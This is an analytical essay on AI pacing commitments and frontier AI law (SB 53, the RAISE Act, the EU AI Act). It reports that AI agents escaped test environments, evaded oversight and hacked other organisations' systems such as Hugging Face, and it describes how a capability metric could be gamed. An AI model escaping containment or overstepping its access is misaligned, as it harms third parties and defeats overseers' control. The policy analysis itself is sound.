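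Companies could argue that they were protecting the public. Engineers made this argument in a Supreme Court case, claiming that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, and the court rejected it. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe. But the prospect of years of litigation and triple damages may deter a company even if it would eventually win.

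A law that required developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely solve the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Felstead considered this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. More modestly, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could explain in new guidelines when a pause for safety would be acceptable. The Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and set common standards. Since it is not a law, it probably gives them little protection if those standards ever include a pause.

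### Checking that rivals have stopped

A developer will hesitate to pause unless it can tell that its competitors have paused too. Alaga and Schuett note that nothing would enforce their scheme by default. They suggest protecting employees who report violations, or letting an outside body read documents, interview staff and attend meetings.

Amodei's embedded evaluators would do much of this. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and calls them the key to verifying any promise about pacing. An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether Anthropic had postponed its training run or had merely finished the previous one. The auditors hired under the Accord may see less, because their task is to assess whether a company's controls work, which doesn't necessarily include finding out what it is training.

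Embedded evaluators are probably the easiest step to take before the legal questions are settled, because each company could adopt them on its own without agreeing to limit anything. They would also make later promises easier to believe, since rivals would no longer have to rely on a company's own account of what it was doing.

### What a common limit would measure

Joint limits also need a measure that works across companies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) quote and examine the plan in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

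Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. It is a definite number that a developer can calculate without deciding whether the model is dangerous.

Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies, doesn't correspond to any particular ability that evaluators could act on, and misses improvements made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game it, for instance by building an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z". Such a model would be very bad at predicting ordinary text that contained the letter, so its high perplexity would make it seem less capable than it was.

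They still think the proposal would be good, though less good than others, and that it could be part of a larger scheme. Perplexity, like the Bank of England's unemployment figures, can be accurate but a poor guide to what matters. If developers relied on perplexity alone, they could hold back harmless models or release dangerous ones.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, start from the harm instead. They want a common minimum that outsiders can audit, while any company stays free to be stricter. For each kind of attack, they calculate

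expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that one succeeds and h is the harm each success does. The model's contribution is the difference between the result with AI and the result without it. They then adjust this for how the developer releases the model.

Suppose, hypothetically, that criminals attempt a type of attack 1,000 times a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 percent, the expected harm rises by $25 million, to $45 million. If releasing the model only to vetted users reduces that increase to a fifth, AI adds only $5 million. Releasing the model's weights could push the increase above $25 million. A developer could therefore stay below the limit by restricting access, without making the model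 less capable.

The approach works unevenly across the three areas the paper covers:

- **Cyberattacks.** The trigger would be an amount of expected extra harm per year. The researchers estimate one, but describe their inputs as illustrative. They take annual cybercrime losses worldwide to be about $500 billion, and the range around that figure runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion.
- **Biological weapons.** They found too little evidence to defend any number. The method shows only what evidence is missing.
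- **Automated AI research.** They don't try to estimate harm. Auditors would measure how fast AI is improving, establish the past trend and check whether a new model breaks it.

A trigger based on the trend might already have been met. Amodei believes progress has accelerated sharply since the summer, and Larsen and colleagues see a remarkable acceleration in Pachocki's graph over the past year or so. Whether this acceleration met the trigger would depend on which measure it used and how large a break from the trend it required, and companies would have a strong interest in both choices.

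The researchers also found that the leading frameworks have too little in common for a joint limit. OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks resembles Google DeepMind's, but neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which Astra crossed. Under their own frameworks, OpenAI's two closest rivals would not have had to do anything if one of their models had crossed that threshold.

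### China

Even if American companies solved all these problems, they would still have competitors abroad. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In September he hoped pacing would gain a year or two, which is longer than that lead.

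He would protect the lead by tightening controls on chips, and Mowshowitz agrees that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland does not think this is enough. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would have American companies pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China they were serious. If negotiations failed, he would have them resume as slowly as they safely could.

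An agreement looked distant at the end of 2026. Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. A hotline can help after an accident, but neither country could use it to check whether the other had slowed down. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down calls for closer cooperation, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

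### Suspicions of commercial motives

Some critics think Anthropic wants regulation because it would hurt competitors. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon*, published before the two essays, argued that people should be wary when somebody with so much money at stake calls for aggressive regulation. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the November proposals as regulations of Amodei's own design for every frontier company, and reported an unenthusiastic response outside Anthropic.

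The pause doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters figures cited by Parekh. Karnofsky had expected a pause to make the company look alarmist and help its rivals raise money. But share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have thought six weeks was too short to matter, so the rise is weak evidence of how they would react to a long pause.

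Whether a limit favours the leader depends on its form. If every company must wait 60 days before using a new model for research, the leader can stay roughly as far ahead as it was, whereas a fixed limit on capability lets the others catch up while the leader waits. The suspicion that a limit favours the leader therefore applies more to Amodei's waiting period than to OpenAI's common limits, though a company that expected to fall behind would also benefit from a fixed limit.

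Parts of Amodei's proposal would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. He wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas of safety regulation, and says complying with safety rules should not shield a developer from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with both positions. But in October he had criticised a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted for overriding too much state law, so sceptics have good reason to judge the company by the bills it supports in Congress.

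## Laws that hold developers to their published frameworks

Amodei's proposals would need new laws, but a weaker kind of law already exists. Since 1 January 2026, a large AI developer that breaks its own frontier safety framework has also broken California law. The state made each company's published rules binding, but it did not write them or decide how much risk they may allow. The law therefore helps only if a company has put a promise in its framework and hasn't since changed it.

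### What SB 53 requires

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or other crimes, or a model that evades control.

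The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. But the company chooses the thresholds, and nothing on the list requires it to promise a delay.

The law also imposes some duties directly:

- A company must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, or earlier, summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved.
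- If it makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
- It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
- It must regularly send the same office a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.
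- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how it manages them, or whether it follows its framework, although honest and reasonable mistakes are exempt.

The duty to report at release would have settled much of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card, provided the model was large enough for the law to cover.

A company that breaks any of these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for OpenAI or Google it is trivial. In the earlier worked example, the fine alone would add almost nothing to the penalty for breaking a promise. A court's finding that a company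 had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt it more than the fine. An investigation can also uncover a breach that outsiders would have missed, which makes the company's other losses more likely.

SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have imposed the punishment anyway. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Contractors lost their protection, though other employees can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone for talking to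 journalists, so the six people who told Kahn about OpenAI's missing computing power would have gained little from it.

### How to weaken a threshold legally

Suppose a developer's framework requires strict filters on any model that at least doubles novices' success at planning a biological attack, and its new model makes them 2.5 times as successful. If the developer releases the model without the filters, it breaks its framework and the attorney general can sue. It can instead comply by raising the threshold from double to triple, releasing the model with ordinary safeguards, and publishing the new framework with a reason, such as that the old test exaggerated the danger.

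The developer cannot lie about its reason, and it has to summarise the test results when it releases the model. Outsiders could therefore work out that the model would have crossed the old threshold, as they did with xAI's Grok 4. But the developer doesn't need any official to accept its reason. The 30 days also start when the developer changes the rule, so it might release the model before anybody outside has seen the new one. The law doesn't make clear whether the old text, still on the company's website, binds the developer in the meantime.

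The law also doesn't define "material modification". When Anthropic narrowed its insider rule in May 2025, it called the change a "minor revision". A company that made such a change today could argue that it didn't have to justify the change.

Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year wait before new economic rules take effect. That would be far too long for AI, but California could require a company to publish a weaker threshold some weeks before relying on it. The company could still correct a bad rule, and critics would have a chance to object before the model's release.

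### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that rule and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law.

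The EU's AI Act goes further because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whatever their own frameworks say. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10^25 operations. DLA Piper (2025) points out that this threshold is lower than California's, which is 10^26. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, explains one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

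Under the code, each company defines its own risk tiers and decides what level of risk is acceptable. It must give its framework to the European Commission, and it promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The companies made similar promises in Seoul, but now a regulator can examine how they reached their conclusions.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
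|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable risk? | The developer | The developer | The developer proposes it, but the Commission can disagree |
| Can a regulator reject a framework? | No, but the attorney general can sue if it omits a required subject | No approval needed | The Commission can find it inadequate and demand changes |
| Can a regulator block a model? | No | No | Yes, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
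| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026. If the developer in the earlier example raised its threshold to three times, the Commission could decide that the new framework no longer controlled the risk adequately. It could then order better safeguards or keep the model off the European market. It could also fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. The fine may be less than the developer would lose by delaying an important model, but the power to block the model removes much of the benefit of breaking the rule.

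### Separate documents for promises and for law

OpenAI and Anthropic responded to these laws by writing new documents while keeping their voluntary policies. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. OpenAI presents it as its framework under SB 53 and also uses it to summarise the framework that the EU code requires.

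This division affects which promises California can enforce:

| Promise | Where it is | Can California enforce it through SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI won't release a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels | Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, but OpenAI decides what is acceptable |
| OpenAI will halt development at the Critical threshold until it has specified safeguards | Preparedness Framework | Probably not |
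| OpenAI will announce it publicly if it lowers safeguards because of a rival | Preparedness Framework | Probably not |
| Anthropic will apply safeguards matched to its risk tiers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes |
| Anthropic will publish Risk Reports and, in two narrow cases, delay a model | Responsible Scaling Policy | Probably not |

The difference is clearest in the cybersecurity rules. The highest tier in OpenAI's legal document has nearly the same definition as the Critical threshold that Astra crossed, but reaching it doesn't trigger a halt. OpenAI says there that a model with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development", which suggests, without quite stating, that a model with unacceptable risk may not be. In Europe, the code's rule on development partly fills this gap.

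The legal document also mainly covers models that OpenAI has released. It applies to internal models only "in some cases", when they might get around the company's oversight. This leaves out much of what matters, because OpenAI's most serious known incident involved models being tested.

OpenAI says it uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Keeping experimental rules free of penalties is reasonable, because a company might otherwise not publish them, but it makes the most demanding promises the hardest to enforce. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic removed its pause commitment in February 2026, but the commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, so the law probably didn't require Anthropic to justify the change, though it did so at length. Even if the law had applied, Anthropic could have lawfully dropped the commitment by publishing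 its reasons.

The separation may not hold up in court. SB 53 defines a framework by what it contains: "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risks. The Preparedness Framework arguably fits that description, and OpenAI's legal document refers readers to it for details on who makes decisions. The ban on misleading statements also extends beyond the legal document. A company that claimed to follow its voluntary policy while secretly ignoring it could be liable, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

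### The hack that nobody had to report

SB 53's first serious test came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to the state, the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

This is because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which for property means more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls can count without causing harm, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. The committee analysis says that late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that caused actual harm, so an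 earlier draft might have covered the attack.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California on 21 August to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes the company as the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training or testing. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but perhaps not an agent that took over computers without reaching any confidential data.

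OpenAI requested a law after its reputation had been damaged, so the request is weak evidence that its views had changed. But the company had good reason to want one, because it was already adding costly monitoring and a law would make its rivals pay for monitoring too. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's.

California has since acted more broadly. In September Newsom signed two laws on independent AI auditing, which OpenAI supported. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the state has until 2029 to set up its register of auditors, which is slow compared with the pace of AI. Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Newsom also ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations later that month.

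### California sues under older laws

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits deceptive business practices, and a public nuisance statute, which lets the state act against dangers to the public. The title page does not cite SB 53.

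Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation. The state says OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. No court has ruled on these allegations.

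Under the older laws, Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its conduct, whereas the only remedy SB 53 provides for a broken framework is a fine. If he wins, developers will have to take more care with anything they tell the public about safety, including in documents they call voluntary. But a deception claim works best against a company that breaks a promise while pretending to keep it, and would be much harder to bring against one that openly withdraws its promise, as Google did with its pledge on weapons.

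A state may also have a contract with the developer that it can enforce. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, says that OpenAI accepted binding security commitments when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model. Such an agreement is harder to change than a framework because the company needs the state's consent.

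### The Commission prepares to investigate

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they contained and tested their models.

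The Commission may have trouble showing that the law applies. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests in question. If they are right, the EU can block a dangerous model from release but can do little about an accident during its training. An investigation could still look at how the companies manage risks from models they already sell in Europe.

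### Does the law make companies promise less?

Legal penalties could discourage companies from making ambitious promises. A company's lawyers are likely to ask whether each sentence could lead to a lawsuit, and to remove or soften the ones that could. OpenAI's legal document shows signs of this. It says the company "may solicit" advice from outside experts, and describes much of its approach to loss of control as exploratory. It also says that OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to do so again.

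On the other hand, the laws have made companies address some risks that they had dropped from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's legal document addresses persuasion again, for example, because the EU code covers harmful manipulation. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons, none of which has a threshold in the current version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The legal documents are worded more cautiously but sometimes cover more risks, and companies have kept their voluntary policies alongside them.

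A modest promise that a company must keep may be more useful than an ambitious one it can abandon. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years and, as far as is publicly known, never caused a pause. But a modest promise is only more useful if it requires something the company wouldn't have done anyway, and SB 53 doesn't guarantee this because it makes a company describe its thresholds without requiring them to be strict.

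Fixed thresholds in law can also go out of date. SB 53 uses training compute to decide which models it covers, but developers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it. In December 2026 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many of SB 53's rules would not apply to those models. The EU's lower threshold covers more of them, and the Commission can also designate models below it.

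California addressed part of this problem by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions. But the legislature would still have to pass any updates, and AI can change a lot between recommendations.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues (2026) write that lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. They propose letting companies design their own safety practices while the government collects evidence and checks the companies' claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by AEI, a conservative think tank, also treats transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

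Laws that hold developers to their own published frameworks let a company change its capability thresholds at any time. This is a good answer to the objection that thresholds will become obsolete, but it also means the law cannot stop a company from weakening them. Checks on compliance have worked less well so far. The state learned little from OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas, if the complaint is accurate, and the law didn't require a report of the incident that prompted them. Better incident reporting and advance notice of weaker thresholds would help without requiring lawmakers to predict future models' capabilities.

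### The prospect of a federal override

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so California's stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

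Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI law by September 2026. The FRONTIER Act and other bills were pending, and the administration was reportedly close to finishing a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, which could be stricter than anything in SB 53.

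The states have prepared for a federal law. California can let companies meet their duty to report incidents by following a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict. Congress could still override the rest of California's law, SB 53, which stops applying wherever federal law preempts it. If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring developers to follow their own frameworks, those frameworks would be largely voluntary again in the United States.
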